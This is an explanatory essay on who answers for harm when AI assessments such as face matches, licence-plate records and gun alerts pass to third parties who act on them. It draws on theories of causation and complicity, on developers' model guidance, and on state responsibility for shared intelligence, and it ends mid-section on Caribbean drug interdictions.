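# Responsibility for AI outputs handed to third parties who act on them

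## What changes when an AI assessment passes to someone else?

An AI assessment is an output of an AI system that describes a person, thing or situation to inform a decision. Examples include credit scores, face matches, fraud flags and written opinions on job applicants. The organisation that makes the decision often did not build the system. A lender may buy a score from a bureau, for instance, or a police force may receive a match from a neighbouring force. This raises the question of what responsibilities the maker of an assessment still has once someone else holds it.

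The provider is the party that produces the assessment, or supplies the system that does, and passes it on. The recipient gets the assessment and acts on it. The affected person is the person about or against whom the recipient acts, and usually has no dealings with the provider. If the recipient passes the assessment to someone else, this is an onward transfer, and the first recipient also becomes a provider.

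A fraud investigation in North Dakota involved all of these roles. Police in West Fargo were looking for a suspect who had used a fake identity card. They ran the card's photograph through the search tool of Clearview AI, which has a database of billions of photographs scraped from the internet. The search returned a possible suspect who resembled Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. West Fargo police passed the report to police in neighbouring Fargo, who had similar cases open. According to Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*, a judge signed a warrant on July 1, 2025, and officers arrested Lipps on July 14. She left custody on Christmas Eve, after her lawyer found bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes.

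West Fargo's detectives thought they had too little evidence to charge anyone over the incident in their own city, as MPR News reported in *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). Fargo's detectives used the same match to seek a warrant. They had received it without being told what West Fargo had submitted to the software, and they wrongly assumed that the submission included surveillance photographs as well as the card.

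*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) traces the chain of parties named in the EU's AI Act. The provider of a general-purpose model gives technical information to a "downstream provider", which builds an application on the model. The downstream provider supplies the application, with instructions for use, to a "deployer" such as a personnel department. The deployer tells job applicants what part the system played and must be able to explain the decision if they ask, but it can explain only as much as the companies further up the chain have disclosed. Fargo's detectives would have no obvious place in this scheme, because they received a result but did not operate the system.

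### Handing over an output and handing over a model

A company that offers a model over the internet runs it on its own computers, so it can log or decline any request, correct the model for all customers at once, or close an account. (A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, loses these powers over each downloaded copy.) The company has no such control over an assessment once it has been delivered. Anyone can paste a score or a name into an email, and the next reader can use it without any software or permission.

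When an AI assessment passes to someone else, the provider is the first to lose track of how it is used. Flock Safety sells cameras that read the licence plates of passing cars and log where each car was. In 2025 Texas police searched such records from departments across the country for a woman who had left the state to get an abortion. One of the departments was in Mount Prospect, Illinois, where the police chief had not known that his department had opted into the sharing feature, as Axios reported in *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025). Researchers call the limit of what each party can see along a supply chain its "accountability horizon", a term that *Position is Power* (2025) applies to chains of companies that each add hidden instructions to the same model. Each party can see even less when the output goes to another AI system. *Recourse,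 Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes AI systems that use other systems' outputs as inputs, often with little documentation of the dependency, and *AI Supply Chains* (2025) shows, with formal results and experiments, that explanations of a decision become less faithful as the chain grows longer.

People also can't reliably recall an assessment once they have passed it on. Omnilert, a Virginia company, makes software that searches school camera footage for guns, and its staff review the alerts and forward some of them to the school. According to a timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), Omnilert issued an alert at Kenwood High School in Maryland at 7:04 one evening, and by 7:06 school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer at 7:17, and the first patrol officer arrived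 at 7:23. One of the students outside had been eating a bag of Doritos. Four teenagers have since sued. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) gives their account, in which the principal had sent on a screenshot of the original footage, and officers with guns drawn ordered the four onto their knees and handcuffed them. Maryland's inspector general for education found that users who enlarged an image or watched the video on a phone could miss the cancellation notice. The cancellation changed the alert's status in Omnilert's system but could not change a screenshot.

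The provider also loses the power to refuse further uses of the assessment. In August 2025 Flock paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies. It could do this because the agencies searched a database that Flock runs. Such a pause stops new searches but leaves earlier results with the officers who found them. A provider can likewise decline a new request for an assessment, but others can reuse an old one without asking.

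### Rules, oversight and intention

Handing an AI assessment to someone else matters partly because the provider and recipient may be bound by different rules, work under different oversight and want different things.

License plate data can pass to agencies that work under different rules. Illinois forbids operators to share plate data for enforcing immigration or abortion laws, yet 14 Illinois agencies that publish their sharing lists gave access to 551 agencies outside the state, including some in Texas. Adams (2025), in *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law*, took the count from transparency pages run by Flock, the camera company. The Illinois secretary of state also accuses Flock of breaking the law by giving federal border officers access. Flock disputes the legal conclusion and describes the federal pilots as work against human trafficking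 and fentanyl. Passing an output across a border can also bring its provider under another jurisdiction's rules. The EU's AI Act applies to providers abroad when someone uses their system's output in the Union, so it may cover a risk score that a firm in Lagos produces for a European lender. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), which gives that example, adds that the Act has no detailed test for when an output counts as "used".

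Oversight differed in the Lipps case. Fargo's police chief later banned West Fargo's matches because, he told reporters, "we don't know how it's run or how it's overseen". Fargo's leadership had not known that West Fargo bought the tool and would not have allowed its use.

Intentions can also differ. Techdirt's *Flock Safety & Texas Sheriff Claimed License Plate Search* (2025) cites records showing that Texas deputies searched Flock's data in an abortion investigation, although the sheriff and the company had described it as a search for a missing person. Intention is the hardest of these differences for a provider to detect, because a provider can look up laws and inspect a review procedure but knows a search's purpose only from what the searcher types in.

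### Error and misuse

An assessment can do harm when it is wrong and the recipient relies on it, or when it is right and the recipient puts it to a wrongful use. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), written for a US government agency, puts both in one long list of risks, which includes "inaccuracy" and capacities that fall into the hands of bad actors. It is easy to tell the two apart by asking whether the recipient's act would have been proper if the assessment had been true. If Lipps had committed the fraud, her arrest would have been ordinary police work, so hers is a case of error. When a plate reader correctly places a woman's car on a road in Illinois, the problem under Illinois law is the purpose of the search.

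The error in the Lipps case may not have been in the software. Clearview's tool compared a photograph on a card with photographs online, but as Fargo's chief pointed out, the photograph on a fake card need not show the person who carries it. The tool may have found a fair match for the face on the card, but that match was poor evidence of who had stood in the bank. Lipps says in her lawsuit, which ABC News describes in *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), that she did not look like the woman in the surveillance footage. More accurate face recognition would not have prevented this kind of error, which arises in the handover when the recipient takes the answer to one question for the answer to another.

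Error and misuse call for different duties because different parties hold the relevant facts. The provider knows, or can find out, how often its system is wrong and what went into a given result, so it can improve the system, state its limits and correct mistakes. The recipient holds the facts about misuse, including who they are, what they want and whom they answer to. A warning that a score is often wrong may slow down a careless recipient, but it gives a malicious one no reason to stop. To guard against misuse, a provider has to choose its recipients, restrict their purposes and stop supplying those who break the terms.

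### One flag in three pairs of hands

Suppose an AI system flags bank customers who have probably sent money to a certain foreign political movement, and that their own country requires them to declare such payments. The flag catches 90% of the customers who did send money and wrongly marks 5% of those who did not. How far a recipient should trust a flag depends on a further number, the share of true cases among the people screened. If that share is *p*, then

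share of flags that are right = 0.90*p* ÷ (0.90*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)).

If 1 in 100 of 10,000 customers is a true case, the system flags 90 of the 100 true cases and 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 people. About 15% of the 585 flags are right. If 1 in 10 is a true case, the system flags 900 of the 1,000 true cases and 450 of the other 9,000, so about 67% of the flags are right. The system and its error rates are the same in both populations. A provider that tested the system where true cases were common could truthfully report that two in three flags are right, but that figure would be badly misleading for a recipient who screens the general public.

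Now let the flags for the first population, where 1 in 100 is a true case, go to three recipients.

A tax office checks each flag against bank records before it writes to anyone. If this check removes nine in ten of the wrong flags and keeps all the right ones, about 50 wrong flags remain alongside the 90 right ones, and the share of flags that are right rises from 15% to about 64%. The office needs the provider to supply the error rates and the reason for each flag, so that its staff know what to check.

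A payment company suspends every flagged account the same day. It suspends 495 people by mistake to catch 90 true cases. Lowering the false-flag rate from 5% to 1% would reduce the mistakes from 495 to 99. A pause before the suspension would also help if staff used it to look at the evidence. However, automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, can turn a review into a formality.

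The security service of the movement's home country jails donors when they visit their families. The 90 people correctly flagged are the ones it wants to persecute. Cutting the false-flag rate to 1% would spare 396 people from being persecuted by mistake but would not protect those 90, and raising the catch rate to 100% would expose ten more donors. No error rate makes the flag safe to give to the security service, so the provider can protect people only by keeping the flag from reaching it, whether directly or through the tax office.

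Real systems show the same gap between a score and its meaning. The Kenwood lawsuit alleges that Omnilert's software put the probability of a gun at 90%. Yet the inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring had filtered out 96% of what the software first flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the school system over two years required a call to the police. The other forwarded alerts were not all mistakes, Matthews notes, since some concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a second look. Someone who saw only the 90% would have understood the alert very differently from someone who knew this record.

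Some recipients do act on an AI assessment at once. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit against a detective who, the plaintiff says, relied on a face match alone. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). According to the complaint, the detective's department allowed such matches only as leads.

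Knowing that a person was involved somewhere in the process is not enough to tell which kind of recipient it was. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) sorts AI incidents by a scale from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. On that scale, a "human-in-the-loop" is someone who approved or executed the system's output case by case, so a clerk at the payment company who clicks through 585 suspensions would rank the same as the tax inspector who opens 585 files.

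### Before, at and after the handover

A provider's possible duties can be put in chronological order. Some involve attaching a caveat to the assessment, meaning a condition or warning that limits its use or states its uncertainty. Others rely on an assurance, which is the recipient's promise about how it will use the assessment.

| | Against error | Against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Test the system on people like those the recipient will judge; ask who will review the results | Find out who the recipient is and what it wants; obtain an assurance; refuse if need be |
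| At | State the error rates, what went into the system and which question the result answers | State the permitted purposes and the terms for onward transfer |
| After | Report mistakes that come to light; send corrections to every known holder | Compare actual use with the stated purpose; cut off further supply |

Illinois already requires its police departments to obtain a written declaration from any out-of-state agency before sharing license plate data with it. The agency must declare that it will not use the data to enforce abortion restrictions or immigration law. The statute sets no specific penalty for violating its ban on sharing, and Flock's chief executive has conceded that the company had not built permissions into its system to keep federal users within local rules.

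West Fargo could have corrected Fargo's assumption at the handover with one line saying that the software had been given only the card. Such statements can also serve the provider's own interest. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026) examined a recruitment tool whose stated "intended use" left all decisions to human recruiters. The statement encouraged human oversight and also shifted responsibility away from the provider. The paper concludes that a company that supplies the information behind a decision keeps part of the responsibility for that decision.

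How much responsibility the provider keeps is disputed. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), modular supply chains dilute responsibility because each company answers only for the component it controls. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) would divide responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. By that measure, the provider is most responsible before the handover, when it can still refuse. Afterwards it has lost most of its control, though it may learn things the recipient does not know, such as a fault that affected a whole batch of scores. The current lawsuits name different kinds of defendants. The Kenwood students are suing Omnilert, school officials and the police. Lipps is suing only the city of Fargo and the detective who requested the warrant, who had not run the software himself. The city has asked the court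 to dismiss the case, as Electric 94.9 reported in *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026). Whether a recipient's free and informed decision, known in law as an intervening act, relieves the provider of responsibility is a long-standing question in law and ethics.

Duties after the handover depend heavily on preparation. After a cancelled alert brought armed police to a school, Maryland's inspector general looked for ways to prevent a repeat. The Banner reported that the recommendations were to review how many people receive alerts, have staff read them in Omnilert's app instead of in text messages so that everyone sees the same format, and hold regular training. All of these have to be in place before the next alert.

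## When does one party answer for what another freely does?

In most of the cases above, the harm came through someone else's decision, such as a detective asking for a warrant or a deputy typing in a search. The law has rules for helpers, such as Article 16 on states that assist other states' wrongs and the doctrine of aiding and abetting. The underlying moral disagreement is over whether a person who supplies the means answers for what someone else chooses to do with them.

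### Free acts that break the chain

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, two legal philosophers at Oxford, gave the best-known argument for not holding the supplier responsible in *Causation in the Law* (1959). According to *Causing Things and Doing Things*, one of their central concerns was how people single out "the cause" of an event from its countless conditions. Hart and Honoré answered that people who trace a harm backwards usually stop when they reach a free, deliberate and informed human act. Suppose a man throws a lit cigarette into bracken. If a breeze carries the flames to a forest, he caused the forest fire. But if the flames are dying and a stranger pours petrol on them, the stranger's conduct is an intervening act, and the stranger caused the forest fire.

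As the philosopher Peter Lipton explains, Hart and Honoré held that causal judgements in law "appeal to a notion which is part of everyday life", so they did not regard this rule as a technical one.

The best case for their view is that agents act for reasons and can decide otherwise. If we trace an official's jailing of a political donor back to whoever supplied the donor's name, we treat the official as a natural force like the wind. We would also let the official share the blame with many others, including whoever supplied the telephone and map used along the way. Suppliers of ordinary goods would have to investigate their customers' purposes, and customers would have to explain themselves to companies with no authority over them.

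But an act breaks the causal chain only if it is free and informed. A clerk who acts under threat does not act freely. A recipient who relies on a score without knowing how often it is wrong does not make an informed decision, so the harm traces back to the provider. The view therefore protects a provider much better against blame for misuse, where the recipient knows what it is doing, than against blame for error. Hart and Honoré also accepted that some people have a duty to guard against the intervening act. In 1948, an English court held a decorator liable for a theft because he had left his client's house unlocked.

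Software can act on an assessment without a human choosing in each case, which raises a further difficulty. Legal Theory Blog's *Odhiambo on the Automaton as Intervening Cause* (2026) gives an example from Kenyan defamation law, in which a media organisation publishes a defamatory story and a platform's algorithm determines who sees it. Odhiambo calls this a causation problem for which Kenyan law has no developed doctrine. If a payment company's software suspends every flagged account, the last free act before a suspension is the decision to make suspension automatic, which someone may have made months earlier.

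The American philosopher Joel Feinberg objected that the more predictable a free act is, the weaker the reason to stop tracing the causes of a harm at that act. A firm that sells lists of dissidents to a police force known for jailing dissidents can hardly be surprised by the arrests. One can also accept Hart and Honoré's view that the firm did not cause the arrests and still blame it for helping.

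### Complicity

Complicity is responsibility for helping another party to commit a wrong. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), bases it on participation, so that people who intentionally take part in a joint project are responsible for the wrong the group does, regardless of how much difference each of them made. His example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many aircraft that the firestorm would have happened without any one of the crews. If responsibility required making a difference, no crew would be responsible for the firestorm.

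A provider may know about its customer's project without taking part in it. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, extends Kutz's principle to people who participate knowingly, and argues that they are blameworthy even if their contribution turns out to have no causal effect. Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, holds that an accomplice must perform a contributing act, and distinguishes enabling a harm from facilitating or condoning it.

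*On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013) gives the most detailed account. Lepora and Goodin distinguish co-principals, who commit a wrong together and are each fully responsible for it, from accomplices, who make a secondary contribution to someone else's wrong. In their view, an accomplice need not share the wrongdoer's purpose. It is enough that the accomplice knew, or could and should have known, that their own act might contribute to the wrong.

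How much blame the accomplice deserves then depends on four things, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets out as a formula:

blame = (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *S*).

*B* is the badness of the main wrong, *C* is the size of the helper's contribution, and *S* is how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *R* is the helper's responsibility for the contribution, which depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily and what the helper knew. *R* multiplies everything else, so a bank teller who hands over money at gunpoint is complicit but deserves no blame. *S* is only added, so a helper who does not share the wrongdoer's purpose at all can still deserve a good deal of blame.

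The formula works better as a checklist than as a measure. There are no units for badness. The second term also does not contain *B*, so the formula, read literally, adds as much blame for sharing the purpose of a petty fraud as for sharing the purpose of a massacre, unless *S* already reflects how serious the purpose is.

### Many hands

These accounts are easiest to apply to one helper and one wrongdoer. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote that so many officials contribute to government decisions that it is hard to say, even in principle, who is responsible for the results. He called this the problem of many hands. Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after failures in software, equipment design,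 testing and hospital practice. Besides many hands, she listed three obstacles to accountability: people accept bugs as inevitable, they are tempted to blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership while disclaiming liability.

The arrest of Angela Lipps fits the pattern, since Clearview, the two police departments and the judge could each point to someone else who should have caught the mistake. Hart and Honoré's test does not settle who was responsible, because it depends on a fully informed decision and perhaps nobody involved made one.

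Thompson judged each official by what that person contributed and knew, and rejected the idea that responsibility shrinks as more people become involved. If five people could each have checked a match and none did, each of them failed to check it. Nissenbaum wanted clear standards of care for people who build software, and strict liability, which makes a producer pay for harm whether or not anyone can prove carelessness. Her proposal avoids dividing the blame, but it works better for defective products than for accurate ones that people misuse.

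### The three recipients of the flag

The tax office, the payment company and the security service each received the same flags for undeclared political payments, 90 of them right and 495 wrong.

If the tax office knows the error rates, the provider bears almost no responsibility on any of the accounts. The inspectors make their own informed decision, and enforcing a legitimate declaration rule isn't wrong, so no one can be complicit in wrongdoing by helping with it. The check will still miss some wrong flags, but the provider is responsible for those only if it was careless or withheld information the inspectors needed.

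In the payment company's case, the provider's responsibility depends largely on what it told the company. If the provider advertised only the two-in-three figure, from a population where true cases were common, the company relied on a misleading claim when it made the mistaken suspensions. Under Hart and Honoré's test, the harm then traces back to the provider. The provider is at fault for its own claim rather than for complicity, since a company that was honestly misled may not be a wrongdoer. If instead the company knew that only about 15% of the flags were right and suspended everyone flagged anyway, it made an informed choice. Hart and Honoré would then trace the harm no further back than the company, while Lepora and Goodin would still ask whether the provider knew what the company planned.

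The accounts disagree most about the security service. Its officers act freely and know what they are doing, so by Hart and Honoré's test the provider did not cause the jailings. This is uncomfortable because the test excuses the provider most clearly when the recipient acts worst. Kutz would hold the provider responsible if it had joined the service's project, for instance by tuning the flag to find donors with relatives in the country. His account applies less clearly to a provider that sells the same product to anyone who pays, though Lawson's wider principle would cover that provider if it knew what the service was doing.

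Lepora and Goodin's formula gives degrees of blame. The values below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the contribution set at 0.5 throughout.

| Situation | *R* | *B* | *C* | *S* | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment company suspends on flags it knows are mostly wrong; provider knew it would | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Security service deceives a careful provider | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
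| Provider should have seen through the deception | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Provider knew and sold the flag for money | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Provider knew and wanted the donors jailed | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

In the three rows where the provider does not share the service's aim, only *R* changes, mainly with what the provider knew or ought to have found out. That gives a provider a reason to ask who its customers are, but it also tempts the provider not to ask, which is why Lepora and Goodin's "should have known" standard matters so much. If the flag reaches the service through the tax office, the provider's link to the wrong is weaker but may still count. Mellema's concept of indirect complicity could cover such cases.

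### "Someone else would have supplied it"

A provider may reply that refusing would have been pointless, because the security service would have bought a similar flag elsewhere. Bernard Williams gave a well-known version of this argument in 1973. In his example, George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them and is told that a more zealous colleague will take it if he declines.

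The claim that a rival would supply the flag anyway is often uncertain. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the service could buy an equally good flag from a rival. By refusing, the provider keeps an expected 18 of the 90 correctly identified donors off the list (0.2 × 90). If the rival's flag would catch only 60 of the 100 true cases, the expected number rises to 42 (0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 30). A rival may also charge more or take longer, so the objection holds in full only if an equal substitute is certain to be available immediately.

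Even then, the argument proves too much. If two firms are each ready to supply the list, each can say that the other would have done so, and neither is to blame for a list that one of them sold. Kutz avoids this result because he holds participants accountable for the wrong regardless of how much difference they made. Lepora and Goodin count the contribution that an act made "or might make", so a ready substitute does not reduce *C* to zero.

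A better version of the objection is that a scrupulous provider might do less harm than its replacement, for example by supplying the tax office under strict conditions when a rival would impose none. Lepora and Goodin allow that contributing to a wrong can be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve some greater good, although the contribution remains wrong in itself. A provider that relies on this defence has to show that its conditions reduce the harm, so the defence is not available to one that hands over the same list its rival would have, with the same freedom to use it.

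### What developers tell their models

These questions now also arise for AI models, which write assessments on request. A user can give a model a file of bank records and ask which customers probably support a political movement. Some developers publish documents describing how their models should respond to potentially harmful requests.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) tells its model Claude that "direct harms are generally considered worse than facilitated harms" that occur through a third party's free actions. Its example is a locksmith who breaks into a house, who is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar, though both may have behaved wrongly. Claude is to consider whether it would be the proximate cause of a harm, "even though it's not good to be a distal cause of harm". A third party's intervening act therefore reduces responsibility,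 whereas under Hart and Honoré's test it would remove it.

Several of the other factors resemble Lepora and Goodin's. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh how severe and widespread the harm would be, how much difference its help would make, and whether someone deceived it. A user who lies to get help takes on "at least part of the responsibility" for any resulting harm. Anthropic accepts the replaceability argument only in part. Free availability counts in favour of answering a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. But if a user asks Claude for step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases, helping without hesitation "isn't in line with its character", even if the user could find them elsewhere.

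Since Claude usually cannot check who is asking, Anthropic suggests that it imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one user in a million would use them to harm others. This approach suits a provider that sells one flag to many customers, because it makes the provider judge its general policy on supplying the flag as well as each sale. It helps less when users pass an answer on, since the people who eventually use it may not be among those who asked.

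OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists harm minimization among five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Those consequences can include what a user does next, so this standard is closer to Feinberg's view than to Hart and Honoré's. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) notes a new instruction that models should not get around prohibitions through delegation or indirect action, which rules out someone else's act as an excuse. Mowshowitz also reports that the Spec's red lines are unchanged. In the 2025 text, these included a rule against using the models to facilitate persecution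 or mass surveillance, which would cover the security service's request.

OpenAI also warns against too much second-guessing. According to the Spec, a model that privately decides what a person really wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The passage is more about users' own choices than harm to others, but it rests on the same respect for free decisions that makes Hart and Honoré's view attractive.

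Neither document settles what the companies owe to the people affected. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes Claude's constitution as a tool for alignment (shaping the model's behaviour), not as a source of legal liability. Anthropic says it wrote the constitution for its general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Anthropic also tells Claude that it need not act as the last line of defence against misuse, because Anthropic and the businesses that build on Claude can have their own safeguards. That is reasonable if those safeguards exist, but if the businesses rely on Claude to refuse, the problem of many hands returns.

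## When is a state responsible for what an ally does with its intelligence?

When states share intelligence assessments with one another, complicity is a matter of law as well as ethics. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of lawyers that drafts and codifies international law, set out the general rule in its Articles on State Responsibility. Under Article 16, a state that aids or assists another state in an internationally wrongful act is responsible if it does so "with knowledge of the circumstances" and the act would also be wrongful if the assisting state committed it. The Articles are not a treaty, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, accepted Article 16 as customary law, which binds states even if they have not signed a treaty.

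A state that helps an ally is responsible only for the help it gives. If it gives the ally a dissident's address, for example, it is responsible for supplying the address, while the ally is responsible for jailing the dissident. Milanovic (2021), in *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations and Complicity under International Law*, points out that this distinction can matter when a court assesses damages.

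### The elements of Article 16

"Aid or assistance" can cover money, weapons, intelligence and the use of airspace. The Commission had positive acts in mind, so a state that merely fails to restrain an ally falls outside Article 16.

The help must also contribute significantly to the wrongful act, but a state can be responsible even if its ally would have managed without the information. Milanovic gives the example of a state that tells an ally's interrogators about a prisoner's irrational fear of insects, after which they shut the prisoner in a small box full of insects. Telling them where to find the person would count too. The link is probably too weak if the help only frees up resources that the ally then uses for the wrongful act.

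Article 16 applies only if the same obligation binds both states, although it may come from different treaties. A state that shares an intelligence assessment is therefore not complicit under Article 16 if the recipient's use of it breaches none of the recipient's own international obligations, even if the same use would have been unlawful for the state that supplied it.

Lawyers mostly agree on these points. They disagree about what the helper must have known or wanted.

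### Knowledge or intent

The disagreement starts with the Commission's own documents. Article 16 mentions only knowledge, but the official commentary adds that the helper must act "with a view to facilitating" the wrongful act, and later that it must have "intended" to do so. Suppose a state sells weapons, only for money, to a government that it knows will use them on civilians. It meets the article's knowledge requirement but arguably lacks the intent that the commentary requires.

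Those who think knowledge is enough find it unacceptable for that seller to escape responsibility. They argue that individuals can already be convicted under customary international criminal law for knowingly helping with war crimes, so an official could go to prison for a sale while the state that ordered it bore no responsibility. They also give the article more weight than the commentary, because the Commission's members scrutinise the commentary less closely.

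Those who require intent reply that states constantly work with partners who have poor records, often for good reasons such as preventing terrorist attacks. A knowledge test would discourage much of this cooperation. They also doubt that governments ever agreed to such a test, and most governments have never stated a view on it.

Government lawyers, academics and others debated when a state is responsible for what an ally does with its intelligence for two days at the University of Nottingham in 2018 and did not settle the question. Horvath and Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2018), in *Workshop on Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations*, record one participant's view that intent is impossible to prove and another's that intent is easier to grasp than knowledge. One participant also said that no state had ever been held responsible for complicity in another state's wrongful act,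 and some doubted that anyone could enforce Article 16. Others replied that states use the article as a framework for decisions and care about their reputations.

The International Court of Justice considered a similar question in the *Bosnia Genocide* case of 2007. Yugoslavia, whose legal successor is Serbia, had given money, weapons and political support to the Bosnian Serb forces that committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995. The Court had little doubt that this aid had helped make the killings possible. But it found no proof that the authorities in Belgrade were "clearly aware" that genocide was coming, since the perpetrators had decided on it only shortly beforehand, so it held that Serbia was not complicit. The Court said that an accomplice must at least know of the perpetrator's genocidal intent, but did not decide whether more is required.

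Serbia still lost because it had breached a separate duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent genocide, although the same conduct did not amount to complicity. For the duty to prevent, it was enough that Serbia knew, or should have known, of a "serious risk". A state that sees only a risk may therefore have some duty, but probably not under Article 16.

Milanovic considers the choice between knowledge and intent a false one. A helper can be more or less certain that its partner will commit a wrong and that the partner will use the help to do so. The helper may or may not want to assist the wrong. Milanovic works through the combinations for a state that shares intelligence with a partner that then tortures a prisoner.

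| Does the helper want to assist the torture? | What does it foresee? | Is it responsible under Article 16? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Torture, and use of its intelligence, as certain or merely possible | Yes |
| No | Both as practically certain | Yes |
| No | One or both as only a risk | Only if it deliberately avoided finding out |

Milanovic argues that a state that wants to help an ally commit a wrongful act is responsible even if it is unsure the act will happen, just as a sniper who means to kill is guilty even if the shot was unlikely to hit. A state that goes ahead when it is practically certain the act will happen also counts as intending to help, as it would under many criminal codes. This reading is persuasive because it holds the arms seller responsible but not states that take ordinary risks with their partners. However, Milanovic presents it as an argument about how lawyers should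 read the rule, and accepts that there is too little state practice to prove it.

One half of the test is easier to meet for intelligence than for weapons. A partner can't unlearn where someone is, and if it intends to commit a wrong, it will almost certainly use any relevant information it has. The supplying state therefore has to think mainly about what the partner intends.

A state, rather than a company, could have given the list of 90 correctly identified donors to the security service that jails them. On Milanovic's reading of Article 16, the state would be responsible if its officials were practically certain that the service would arrest the donors, even if they regretted the arrests. If the service had deceived the officials and they should have noticed, Article 16 would not apply, although Lepora and Goodin would assign the officials some blame.

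### Turning a blind eye

A state could exploit this gap by deliberately avoiding finding out what its partner does. English courts developed the doctrine of wilful blindness for people who avoid knowledge in this way, though lawyers use the term in several senses.

"Wilful blindness" sometimes means only that a court infers knowledge from the circumstances. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice concluded that Albania must have known about mines in its waters because it watched those waters so closely. Others use the term for a duty to enquire, which makes a state responsible for whatever it should have discovered. Milanovic rejects such a duty under Article 16 because the article covers breaches of trade agreements as well as torture, so the duty would burden nearly all cooperation between states. He would accept wilful blindness only where officials deliberately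 avoided information that would have made them practically certain of the wrongdoing.

Such a purpose is hard to prove. The British Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee counted 232 cases between 2001 and 2010 in which British personnel kept sending questions or intelligence to foreign services although they knew of or suspected a detainee's mistreatment or, in the committee's view, should have suspected it. In 22 further cases, British agencies supplied intelligence that enabled a rendition, the secret transfer of a prisoner to another country. The committee found it difficult to understand how senior officers had not seen the pattern by early 2002, but it found no "smoking gun" showing that the agencies had a policy of ignoring reports of mistreatment.

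A pattern of mistreatment may be better evidence of what officials knew than any memo. In Milanovic's view, officials could plausibly claim uncertainty about the first few detainees, but not after years of reports. Even then, one part of a government may hold the reports while another sends the intelligence, so nobody connects the two.

### Common Article 1 and the law of risk

Stricter rules apply in war. Common Article 1, which opens all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, commits states to "respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross reads this as a duty to press other states to obey the laws of war, but some governments and scholars dispute that reading. A narrower duty not to encourage or assist violations is much less disputed.

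Unlike Article 16, this duty covers help to armed groups. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had encouraged violations by giving a CIA manual on psychological operations to the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua.

The Conventions do not specify how much a helper must know. Milanovic suggests a sliding scale. A state that helps a partner deny prisoners of war their physical exercise would be responsible only under the demanding Article 16 test. For serious violations such as torture, a state would be responsible if it was aware of a real risk and shared the intelligence anyway. No court has adopted this scale, but even the Nottingham participants who wanted the strictest test for Article 16 were comfortable with a less strict one here.

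Governments have accepted a risk-based test for weapons. When they negotiated the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, the United States proposed banning transfers made "for the purpose of facilitating" war crimes. Mexico objected that no government would admit to such a purpose, and the final text bans transfers when the exporter knows the buyer will use the arms to commit war crimes. It also bans exports that carry an "overriding risk" of serious violations. The treaty does not cover intelligence, though Milanovic sees no principled reason to assess the risks of sharing intelligence differently.

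Risk-based rules put states in a hard position when the cooperation does a lot of good. Intelligence given to Iraqi and Kurdish forces helped defeat the Islamic State, but some of those forces may have tortured captured fighters. Milanovic doubts that the law allows a state to weigh such benefits against the risk of torture except in extreme cases. A state can decide that the benefits justify the risk, but it will usually be responsible if the harm occurs.

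### The boats in the Caribbean

Britain bases intelligence assets in its Caribbean territories. For years it helped the United States find vessels suspected of carrying drugs, according to unnamed sources in a November 2025 CNN report carried by the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian. The information usually went to Joint Interagency Task Force South, a Florida-based group with representatives from several countries. The US Coast Guard then stopped the boats, seized the drugs and detained the crews.

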